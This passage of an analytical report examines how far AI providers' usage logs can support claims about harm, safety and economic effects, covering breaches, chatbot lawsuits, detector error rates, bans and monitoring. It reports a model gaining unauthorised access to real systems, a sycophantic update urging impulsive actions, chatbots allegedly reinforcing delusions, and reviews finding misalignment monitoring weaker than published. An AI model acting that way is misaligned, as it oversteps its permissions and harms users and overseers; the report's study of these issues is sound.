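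The count of reports has errors in both directions. It leaves out public bodies and most financial and telecommunications firms, which report through other ministries. But when a contractor suffers a leak, both the contractor and the company that hired it may report it. On 13 November, an attack on one service, KARTE, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If half of those companies filed reports, that attack alone would add 1,100 reports, more than the commission received in the first 16 days of October. So part of the October surge could reflect a few attacks on shared suppliers.

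Other counts differ in scope. MM Research Institute found 237 breaches in all of November, 52 of them at suppliers of business software, where the monthly figure had been below 10 until the summer. Tokyo Shoko Research counts only breaches at listed companies and their subsidiaries, according to ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026).

None of these figures shows how many of the attackers used AI, and the commission's table has no column for it. *Double Trouble* reports that AI is "thought" to have helped with many of the breaches, and Japan's National Cybersecurity Office says this is possible, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* (2026). A victim can usually find traces of an intruder on its server, but not of the software the intruder used to plan the next step.

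The British evidence on this point is better. The frameworks search exhaustively and make a lot of noise, so defenders can often recognise them. The NCSC could name the most prominent one, Artex. Recognising a framework links an attack to AI but not to a particular model, because attackers can connect a framework to whichever model they can get. The agency also warns that future frameworks may be quieter, and then victims would report the same break-ins without being able to link them to AI.

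It is harder to tell whether the victims would have been safe without AI. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But the NCSC also says that AI can take just minutes to find a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. Some companies therefore suffered a breach earlier than they would have without AI, and others suffered one that might never have happened, but a breach report looks the same in both cases.

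Reports of harm also take time to accumulate. On 3 November, officials had not yet seen a rise in the exploitation of software flaws to match the surge in newly discovered ones (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise to September.

### Families and bystanders in the chatbot lawsuits

In the chatbot lawsuits, by contrast, the provider has the whole conversation, and the people who were hurt may have little or none of it.

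In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, whose conversations with ChatGPT they found on his phone. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Both figures describe the logged conversations and don't measure the harm to his family.

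Other plaintiffs act for people who may never have used the chatbot. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. The son had posted videos of some of his chats online, and without them her family might never have suspected a connection. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give the estate the full chat history.

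In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user's account over violent content and decided not to alert the police. The following February, that user carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The suits that followed in 2026 include one by the family of a badly wounded girl. A ban is often the last thing a log records about a dangerous user, so a provider that counts bans as harm prevented would miss cases like this one.

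The claims in these lawsuits are allegations, and a court may find that the chatbot made no difference. Relatives of people with severe delusions were in danger before chatbots existed. The suits are strong evidence that such harm is possible, but they can't show how common it is. For a service with a billion users, a dozen known deaths could be far more or far fewer than chance would produce, depending on how many other deaths nobody has connected to a chat.

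### Harm without a malicious user

Many users who burden other people mean no harm. For example, an employee pastes a brief into a chat assistant, gets an eight-page report and forwards it unread. A colleague then spends an hour discovering that the report is useless. The conversation with the assistant was short and ended without a complaint, so a classifier would probably count it as successful automation.

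He and colleagues could see the burden on code reviewers in one company's records. Harm to others can also be measured by asking the people affected. For *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Rosen Kellerman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,150 US desk workers, 40 per cent of whom said that in the past month they had received AI-made work that looked finished but lacked substance. These recipients estimated that dealing with each instance took them nearly two hours.

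The two-hour figure may be inaccurate. The developers in METR's study misjudged the effect of AI on their working time by about 40 percentage points, and irritated people probably remember the worst cases. Respondents also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, so they may have blamed AI for some ordinary bad work and not noticed when it was used in good work.

Software maintainers can measure this harm better because they check what they receive. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, and the project used to pay people who reported security flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from above 15 per cent to below 5 per cent in 2025. A fall from 15 to 5 per cent means checking twenty reports, instead of about seven, to find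 one real flaw. He ended the payments in January 2026, partly because of AI-written reports, though he can't know exactly how many of the bad reports a model wrote.

The burden has since changed as models have become good at finding real flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Fixing these flaws benefits everyone who uses the software, but the work still falls on people who did not ask for the reports.

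Publishers lose visits when readers get answers from AI instead of opening the pages the answers came from. Chapekis and Lieb (2025) of the Pew Research Center measured this with the browsing records of 900 US adults, in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to a results page with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to one without. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. This does not prove that summaries halve the traffic, since Google tends to show them for questions, which may have produced fewer clicks anyway.

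*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, with activity on similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and on mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT was then much worse at answering. Six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was about 25 per cent lower than these comparisons implied. OpenAI's log would contain many of the missing questions, but it wouldn't show that people would otherwise have asked them in public, where other programmers could have read the answers.

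### Data that start from the victim

In all these cases, outsiders started with the person or organisation harmed and worked back towards the AI system. Several kinds of records allow this, and they differ in who reports, whom they miss and how anyone decides that AI was involved.

| Source | Who reports | What it misses | How it links harm to AI and to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Volunteers and editors, mostly from news stories | Harm that no journalist covered | The wording of the news story |
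| Crime, fraud and breach reports | Victims, and companies with a legal duty to report | People who are ashamed, expect no help or don't know | The victim's guess, or an investigator's |
| Hotlines | The public, platforms and the hotline's own analysts | Images that stay in private | The look of the image, or the poster's claim |
| Victim surveys | A sample of the population | Rare harms, the dead, and usually companies | The respondent's belief |
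| Court records | People who sue | Cases without money, a lawyer or a known defendant | The company's own records, if a court orders disclosure |

Incident databases can show that a kind of harm exists, but their totals are a poor measure of how much harm occurs. One entry can represent a single embarrassing error or three million images, and the number of entries rises when newspapers take more interest in AI. Entries seldom identify the model more precisely than the news stories they are based on.

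Crime reports come from victims, but only some victims file them. Britain's Office for National Statistics has estimated that fewer than one in seven frauds in England and Wales are reported to the police or the national reporting service. If publicity about cloned voices raised that share from one in seven to two in seven, reported fraud would double even if the number of frauds stayed the same. A victim of a fake bank email can also report what she lost, but she has no way to tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

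Counts from hotlines that collect reports of child abuse images can mislead, even though the hotlines have trained analysts. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than a million reports related to AI in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that most came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it had gathered for training its models, so those reports don't measure what users made with AI. Linking an image to a particular product is also difficult. When Britain's Internet Watch Foundation found sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 in January 2026, it linked them to Grok because users of a dark-web forum said they had used it to make the images.

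How a platform handles complaints also affects what it counts. Fontana and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X. X removed none of the images within three weeks when the report cited lack of consent, but removed them quickly when it cited copyright. A victim who learns this has good reason to file a copyright claim instead, and her case would then be missing from the platform's figures for sexual abuse.

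Victim surveys can measure unreported harm because they include people who never complained. They also include people who weren't harmed, so they give a rate. But rare harms require very large samples. If one adult in a thousand had been the subject of an AI-made sexual image, a survey of 2,000 people would include about two victims. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent of its true value would take about 100 victims, and so about 100,000 respondents. Even a survey that large would miss victims who don't know that the images exist.

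Court records cover the fewest people but offer the best chance of proving that an AI system caused a harm. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI in the High Court over images that users had Grok make of her. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that she had publicly criticised Musk and the chatbot, and that her claim cites a video that she says shows her being chloroformed. She wants damages and an order for "effective and permanent technical measures" against further images. She could identify the developer because Grok works in public under its own name, but someone who received the same video anonymously would not know whom to sue.

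Investigators could sometimes trace harm to an AI model by searching the provider's logs. A hotline or police force could send the provider the text of a fraudulent email or a digital fingerprint of an image, and the provider could look for the reply that contained it. A match would identify the model and the account, and would show how many victims resulted from a single request. But the provider must have kept the conversation, and a small edit to the text or image can prevent a match. The lack of a match would not rule out AI use, because the fraudster may have used another company's product or run an open-weight model on his own computer.

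## How far can logs support a claim that a model is safe in use?

A provider that searches its logs for a reported email or image learns about harm that somebody has already noticed. Developers also use their logs to argue that their products do little harm.

One common claim is that a harmful use is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". Developers also say that they find and ban abusers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes hackers, fraudsters and state propagandists who used Claude, and the company says it disrupted the activity in each case. A third claim is that a launch brought no new problem. According to the same report, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's most capable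 models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, apart from one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

### Rare signs among 800 million users

OpenAI estimated what share of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* used that figure to convert the rate for psychosis and mania into a number of people. The table does the same for all three of OpenAI's rates.

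| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 per cent | 560,000 | 0.01 per cent |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 per cent | 1.2 million | 0.05 per cent |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 per cent | 1.2 million | 0.03 per cent |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. OpenAI counted 560,000 people who showed signs of illness. Windows Central described them as people turning to the chatbot for mental health help, but someone in a manic episode may be asking for a business plan.

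The same estimate can be described as "extremely rare" or as 1.2 million people a week showing signs of suicidal planning. Counting messages instead of people makes the problem look smaller, by a factor of seven for psychosis and mania. The share of people showing signs of suicidal planning over a year would be 0.15 per cent, the same as the weekly share, if they were the same people every week, but 7.8 per cent, or about 62 million people, if they were different people each week. OpenAI could work out the yearly figure from its account histories, but outsiders can't.

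The estimates also depend on a detector that makes mistakes, and its false positives matter most when the condition is rare. Suppose that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80 per cent of them would flag 560 people correctly. If it also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everyone else, that would add 999 people. The reported rate would then be 0.16 per cent, more than twice the true rate. If the same detector looked for something that 20 per cent of users show, it would flag 160,000 people correctly and only 800 wrongly.

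When a condition is rare, nearly everyone is without it and could be flagged by mistake. Cutting the false alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand would lower the reported rate from 0.16 to 0.07 per cent, even if the users had not changed.

An analyst can correct for both sorts of mistake:

true number = number flagged × precision / recall

Precision is the share of flagged people who really show the signs, and recall is the share of people with the signs whom the detector flags. If OpenAI's 560,000 is a raw count of flagged users, the true number would be about 250,000 with a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 80 per cent, or about a million with a precision of 90 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent. OpenAI discusses this trade-off in a footnote, comparing its detector to a test for a rare disease, but it doesn't give its precision or recall or say whether it has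 already corrected the count for them. It warns that the estimates may change materially.

Clinicians could estimate a detector's precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, to within 5 percentage points by reading 500 of them. Recall, the share of real cases that the detector flags, is harder to measure because it requires finding missed cases among everybody else. If 0.07 per cent of users are real cases and the detector misses half of them, only one unflagged user in about 2,900 is a missed case, and finding 100 would mean reading the conversations of some 290,000 people. Reading mainly the conversations that the detector nearly flagged would avoid most of that work, but would reveal little about cases very different from those its designers expected.

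OpenAI also reported that a model update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65 per cent, but did not give the starting rate. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply a week, a fall from 20 to 7 per cent would leave 84,000 people a week with an unsatisfactory one, and a fall from 2 to 0.7 per cent would leave 8,400. The new model's 91 per cent score on OpenAI's tests doesn't show the rate in ordinary use, because the company chose the test conversations for their difficulty and says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

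Later figures have the same limitation. In 2026 OpenAI said that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant had improved by 52 per cent in cases of possible harm to others and by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm. These figures describe the model's replies, so they don't update the estimate of how many people are at risk. A new estimate would be hard to interpret anyway, since OpenAI has said that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

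Outsiders can test AI models' replies without usage logs. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. Those conversations are probably hard for a detector to classify too, because a novelist and a person in danger may write the same thing.

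### Bans count only the abusers who were caught

OpenAI says that "when we detect" an attempt to plan or carry out violence, it takes action, which can include revoking access. This promise covers only the cases it detects, so a company that caught one abuser in a hundred and banned everyone it caught could truthfully say the same. The number of bans doesn't show how much abuse goes undetected either, because it rises both when abuse increases and when detection improves.

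Studies of banned accounts have the same gap. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and that had enough detail for a thorough assessment. It concluded that attackers were using AI in later, more complex stages of their operations. Attackers who hid their purpose well, perhaps by giving Claude only small, innocent-looking pieces of the work, are the least likely to be in that sample.

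A detector can also stop working without anybody noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's post about the company's report on ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons. An absence of bans could therefore mean that the classifier wasn't working or that nobody was abusing the platform.

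A single search of transcripts can miss a serious incident, as happened when Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which came to light when staff assembling transcripts to share with METR discovered a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

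That search is much better, and finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A scan that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like.

Detection also has to lead to action. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the small team that reads disturbing ChatGPT messages cannot keep up with them. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a failure at the next step, alerting someone who can help.

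### Where banned users go

A ban ends an account, but its owner can open another one or use a different model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier disruption. The operation was using ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that it apparently meant to generate with other companies' models. OpenAI again found, in its 2026 report of the same title, that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

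Some abusers use stolen access, so they have no account of their own to lose. Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who took AI access keys from a company they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Suppose a provider bans 100 fraudsters. Fifty open new accounts, 35 move to a rival's model or an open-weight one, and 15 stop using AI. The provider reports 100 bans, but the number of fraudsters using AI has fallen by only 15. The bans may still have been worthwhile, since fraudsters who have to rebuild their tools lose time. The provider might recognise some of the 50 who came back, but it couldn't tell the 35 who switched from the 15 who stopped without help from other companies.

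### Estimating the abusers that nobody caught

Other companies can also help a provider estimate how many abusers it has missed, by giving it a separate source to compare with its own detections. OpenAI began one investigation of a scam network in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools.

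Suppose that in one month a provider's own tools flag 400 accounts for fraud. In the same month, banks and messaging services report 100 fraudulent accounts on its platform, and the provider had already flagged 20 of these. Its tools therefore caught 20 per cent of the fraudsters that outsiders found. If they also caught 20 per cent of all the fraudsters, the 400 are a fifth of the total:

estimated total = 400 × 100 / 20 = 2,000

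The two sources together found 480 of an estimated 2,000 accounts, so about 1,520 remain undetected. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake, by marking a first catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. The estimate is rough because only 20 accounts appear in both lists, and chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 1,400 to 3,000.

The method assumes that the two sources find people independently, and this is its main weakness when it is used to count abusers. Suppose there are 5,000 fraudsters, of whom 2,000 are careless enough for either source to catch and 3,000 are too careful for either to catch. The lists would be the same as if only the 2,000 existed, so the estimate would still be 2,000. Like the log, the estimate leaves out people who have no chance of being detected.

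Sharing information between the sources also distorts the estimate. If the provider uses the outside reports to flag 30 more of the 100 accounts, the lists contain 430 and 100 accounts with 50 in common, and the estimate drops to 860. To avoid this, the provider has to count only the accounts it had flagged before the reports arrived. The estimate will be too high if the sources tend to cover different accounts. For example, if the provider's tools work best in English and the banks are all in Japan, few accounts will appear on both lists and the estimate will be much too high.

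The lists have to be accurate as well. A fraud victim can usually report the scammer's phone number or email address but not their ChatGPT account, so the provider may not recognise that the same scammer is on both lists. Missing ten of the twenty matches would double the estimate to 4,000. If 100 of the 400 flagged accounts were innocent, removing them would lower the estimate from 2,000 to 1,500. The outside list must also include only scammers who used this provider's model, and victims seldom know whether a scammer did.

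A provider can also check its recall by having testers run abusive conversations on the platform and counting how many its tools flag. The result applies only to the kinds of abuse the testers thought of.

### New models with no recorded misuse

Anthropic's statement about Fable and Mythos is useful evidence because the same team found plenty of misuse of the company's other models. On cyber operations, Anthropic went further and said it had found no malicious activity on either model, which it linked to safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. But attackers who encountered those safeguards may have used an older Claude model or a competitor's model instead. Outside the cyber cases, the statement covers only cases that Anthropic selected as notable and novel.

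A record of no cases puts a limit on how common abuse could be. If a fraction p of accounts are abusive and the provider examines n accounts, the chance that it sees none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Finding no cases among 10,000 accounts is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000. If the detector catches only a fifth of abusers, the limit rises to 15 in 10,000, or 1,500 per million. A developer that reports no misuse of a new model should therefore say how many accounts used it.

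A launch can also create a problem that nobody is looking for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and made it too eager to please. OpenAI later wrote that the model had been validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and that the company "didn't catch this before launch". It rolled the update back. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators had been searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. A report based on those searches could have found no new problem while users were in trouble, even though the log contained all the transcripts.

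Logs can support a strong comparison between models for problems that the developer looks for. The developer could give the new model to a random half of users for a few weeks and run the same detector on both halves. If signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07 per cent of users with the old model, about 400,000 users in each half would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of a quarter in that rate. ChatGPT has enough users to reach that number in a day, which no survey could match. The comparison would still miss harm to third parties, and it would show little about abusers, who choose their own models.

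### From "no harm seen" to "no added risk"

A developer can truthfully say "Our model was not seen to cause harm" if it looked for harm and found none, even if the search was poor. "Our model adds no risk" is a claim about what would have happened without the model, which the logs don't record. For example, someone who tells ChatGPT about a plan to die may have been in as much danger before the conversation, may be alive because of it, or may have been talked further into the plan.

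Researchers can estimate the difference for some dangers with an uplift trial. They give half the volunteers the model and an internet connection, give the other half only the internet, and ask everyone to carry out a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, such as breaking into a practice server. Anthropic's threat report also uses "uplift" for the extra harm that attackers caused with AI. Investigators watched the attackers use Claude and judged the uplift by the speed, scale and depth of their operations. Those judgements may well be right, but nobody watched the same attackers work without Claude.

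To measure harm to users' health, researchers need data on outcomes from outside the platform. They could ask 200 people who had attempted suicide, and 400 similar people who had not, whether they had been confiding in a chatbot. If 30 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second said yes, the odds of having confided in a chatbot would be 1.7 times as high in the first group. This would not prove that chatbots add to the risk, since people in despair may be more likely to seek one out. Better evidence would come from releasing a chatbot to different groups at randomly assigned times and comparing their hospital records, but the study would have to be very large because suicide attempts are rare.

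How far logs can support a safety claim also depends on what the developer compares its model with. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, and criminals use them for 300 attacks a year that they couldn't carry out without AI. If any one company withdrew its model, the criminals would switch to the other two and still carry out 300 attacks. Each company could correctly say that its own model adds no risk, although the three together add 300 attacks a year. A developer that claims its model adds no risk should say whether it is comparing the model with no AI or with the models already on sale.

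### Duties to monitor and report

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the largest and most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, whether the AI caused them directly or indirectly. The definition therefore covers harm to third parties as well as users.

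The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks a provider to send its first report within 2 days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The code also asks providers to monitor models after release, and suggests sources outside the logs, including police and media reports, social media, incident databases and reports from affected people.

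California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Developers of the largest and most capable models, called frontier models, must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They also include injuries that result from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model. One user's suicide or a bank fraud against twenty pensioners would not normally qualify.

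The EU and Californian rules both cover some harm that providers can't see in their logs. The EU code tells companies to look beyond their logs, and California's SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to the state. But the EU reporting deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved, and the Californian deadline starts when it discovers the incident. Neither law makes hospitals, police or banks ask whether AI played a part, so nobody has to report a fraudulent letter if nobody connects it to a model. A provider that searches hard for harm will also have more to report than one that doesn't, so regulators shouldn't treat a low number of incident reports as a sign of safety.

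### What outside reviewers can learn

Independent reviewers can sometimes examine evidence that a developer does not publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is low. Misalignment is a different danger from misuse by customers, but part of the evidence is similar, because Anthropic uses software to monitor logs of how its models behave inside the company.

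In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument using Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

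The reason a model's risk is low matters as much as the rating. Effective monitors may also keep the next model safe, but the protection that comes from a model not being capable enough to do serious damage weakens with every release. Readers of the public report were less able to tell which reason applied.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal report, without wider access to Anthropic's data. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, but it redacted nothing. METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. However, METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

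METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders have to take that judgement partly on trust, but it is better evidence than the developer's own assessment because METR had the chance to disagree and did.

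### Wording a safety claim

A sound claim names the harm, the product and the period, and gives a number of people as well as a rate. It says how the developer searched, how often the search misses cases or raises false alarms, and which harms it could not have found. With invented error rates, OpenAI's claim about suicidal planning could read:

> In one week, our detector flagged 1.2 million people, or 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million users, for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Clinicians agreed with 60 per cent of the flags in a sample, and we estimate that the detector finds half of all users who show such signs. Our best estimate is therefore that 1.4 million people showed them that week. We do not know what happened to them afterwards, or whether ChatGPT made them safer.

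Developers who report how many accounts they banned should also report what share of the abusers reported by outsiders they had already found, a figure they usually leave out. "We banned 400 accounts for fraud, and had already flagged 20 of the 100 that banks and messaging services reported to us" is far more informative than "we banned 400 accounts". Developers should also say how many banned users they later recognised under new accounts, and acknowledge that they can't count those who moved elsewhere.

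For a launch, the developer should report how many accounts it searched, over what period and for which harms, and what the same search found for the previous model. Outsiders can weigh a claim such as "We found no cyberattacks that used the new model among 2 million accounts in its first eight weeks, and our tools caught 80 per cent of the attacks our testers staged." To claim that the model adds no risk, the developer should cite a comparison with people who didn't have the model and name the alternatives they had.

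## What should developers say when they claim an economic effect?

When a developer claims that its product helps workers without replacing them, it is comparing the economy with AI to the economy without it, but its logs cover only the first. To judge how far the logs support the claim, a reader can ask who is in the sample, whom the developer compared them with, which effects the study could not have detected, and which other source could prove the claim wrong. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each made a claim in mid-2026 that is worth checking this way.

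### Google on white-collar displacement

In Google's ATLAS study, Iscenko and colleagues write that they "do not find evidence in ATLAS" that AI is about to cause mass displacement of white-collar workers. They also give most of the reasons to be careful with that statement, including that people who have not adopted AI "are not represented" and that the data can show little about whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring.

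The sample covers two weeks in April 2026 and leaves out paid API requests and Google's business products. Scott Strand, one of the study's economists, told Axios that using the business data "just wasn't even an option for us", because Google keeps no logs for those products. The Axios reporter adds in the story, *Google*, that the missing data could show more automation.

The study makes no comparison that could reveal displacement. Iscenko and colleagues use US employment figures from May 2024 to show how large each occupation is, but they do not track how employment in those occupations changed as AI spread. The words "about to" also make the claim a forecast. If thousands of firms had done what the invented furniture shop did, using Google's paid API, the study's results on occupations and tasks would have looked the same, so those results are not evidence against displacement.

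The measure of automation is also rough. Google's model read a summary of each cluster of similar conversations and put the whole cluster into one of five categories, such as automating a task or drafting part of it. If 40 per cent of the users in every cluster wanted the whole task done and 60 per cent wanted a draft, the model could label every cluster as drafting, and the measured rate of automation would be zero. Iscenko and colleagues call the method preliminary and acknowledge that one cluster may contain several intentions.

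Their best-known result, that under 10 per cent of conversations aimed at full automation, applies only to non-routine cognitive work, such as designing a campaign or testing a hypothesis. For routine cognitive work, which follows fixed rules, the figure was more than a quarter. Routine work includes much of what clerks do, and they are the white-collar workers with the most reason to worry.

Google's figure for how deeply AI has spread changed meaning as people repeated it. Iscenko and colleagues counted a task as using AI if at least 25 people in the sample, anywhere in the world, had used Gemini for it. In the median occupation with at least one such task, 21 per cent of tasks qualified. Iscenko and Strand (2026) wrote in the company's blog post, *Understanding the AI economy*, that AI is used for about 21 per cent of tasks "in a typical job". Axios described the figure as the share of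 tasks for which the average worker uses AI.

These are very different quantities. Take an occupation with 20 tasks and 100,000 workers. If 25 people use Gemini for each of four tasks, the occupation scores 20 per cent, although at most 100 of its workers use Gemini. Doubling the sample would push more tasks over the threshold and raise the score even if nobody changed how they work. The blog post lists the missing products but leaves out the warnings about non-adopters and entry-level hiring, so most people who read the headline never saw those warnings.

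Google's claim that AI is not only for office workers is better supported, because a log is good evidence that a use exists. The sample had more than ten thousand conversations about car mechanics' work, such as testing vehicle parts and rewiring. Some of these users may have been repairing their own cars, although Google first tried to separate work from personal use.

Usage logs give even less support to claims about money. Iscenko and colleagues write that if AI saves people an average of half an hour a week at home, the gain in the United States could be worth about $100 billion. The half hour is an assumption. Ten minutes would give $33 billion, and an hour would give $200 billion. The log can't show which figure is right, and the same study lists whether AI saves time at home among its open questions.

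Google could have worded its main claim like this, using only its own figures:

> In two weeks of April 2026, attempts to have Gemini complete a whole task made up less than 10 per cent of the conversations we classified as non-routine cognitive work and more than a quarter of those we classified as routine cognitive work. We could not classify paid API requests or use of our business products, where firms are most likely to automate work. We cannot tell from our data whether employers are cutting jobs or leaving vacancies unfilled.

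### Anthropic on high-wage work

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared conversations about work in the best-paid third of occupations with those about work in the worst-paid third. The first group used 2.07 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Together, these account for nearly all of the difference. So users did not do less in the conversations where Claude did more. Anthropic concluded that if people stay involved in the most valuable tasks, the pattern "looks more labor-augmenting than labor-displacing".

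The comparison covers chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but leaves out Claude Code and the API, where people delegate most. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output it compared. When a firm fully automates a task, the task moves out of chat, leaving behind the work that still needs a person. We would therefore expect to find a person in nearly every chat even if automation were spreading fast.

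Counting turns is a poor test of augmentation. By Anthropic's definition, a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual is automating the task, however many rounds it takes. Some conversations are also long because Claude misunderstood the request.

The inference also leaves out everyone except the user. For example, a marketing manager who used to commission product descriptions from a junior copywriter might now spend 20 turns writing them with Claude. Because the conversation is long and the manager is closely involved, Anthropic's measures would count it as a person working with AI on well-paid work, even though the copywriter has lost the commission to the same software.

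Payroll data on junior staff could contradict Anthropic's reading, and some evidence in Anthropic's own report already points against it. More than a third of the Claude users who answered its survey thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60 per cent chance of losing their job within a year. These users were reporting fears rather than actual job losses, and they are unusual people, but they work with the junior staff whom the logs leave out.

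The logs support a finding only about conversations. In chat and Cowork, both Claude and the user contribute more when the work belongs to a better-paid occupation. There are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. Anthropic worded its inference as a conditional, called the relationship noisy, and wrote that Claude's impact will show up in employment and productivity figures as much as in logs.

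### OpenAI on expanding jobs

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* is subtitled *How AI is expanding what people do at work*. Chin and Richmond base this claim on the 43.5 per cent of occupation-specific messages that matched another occupation's tasks. Those messages make up 16.8 per cent of all work messages, including generic ones.

Chin and Richmond learned people's roles from their employers' ChatGPT Business accounts, but took the messages from the same people's individual accounts. Someone who used the company account for her main job and her own account for odd jobs would appear to be working far outside her occupation.

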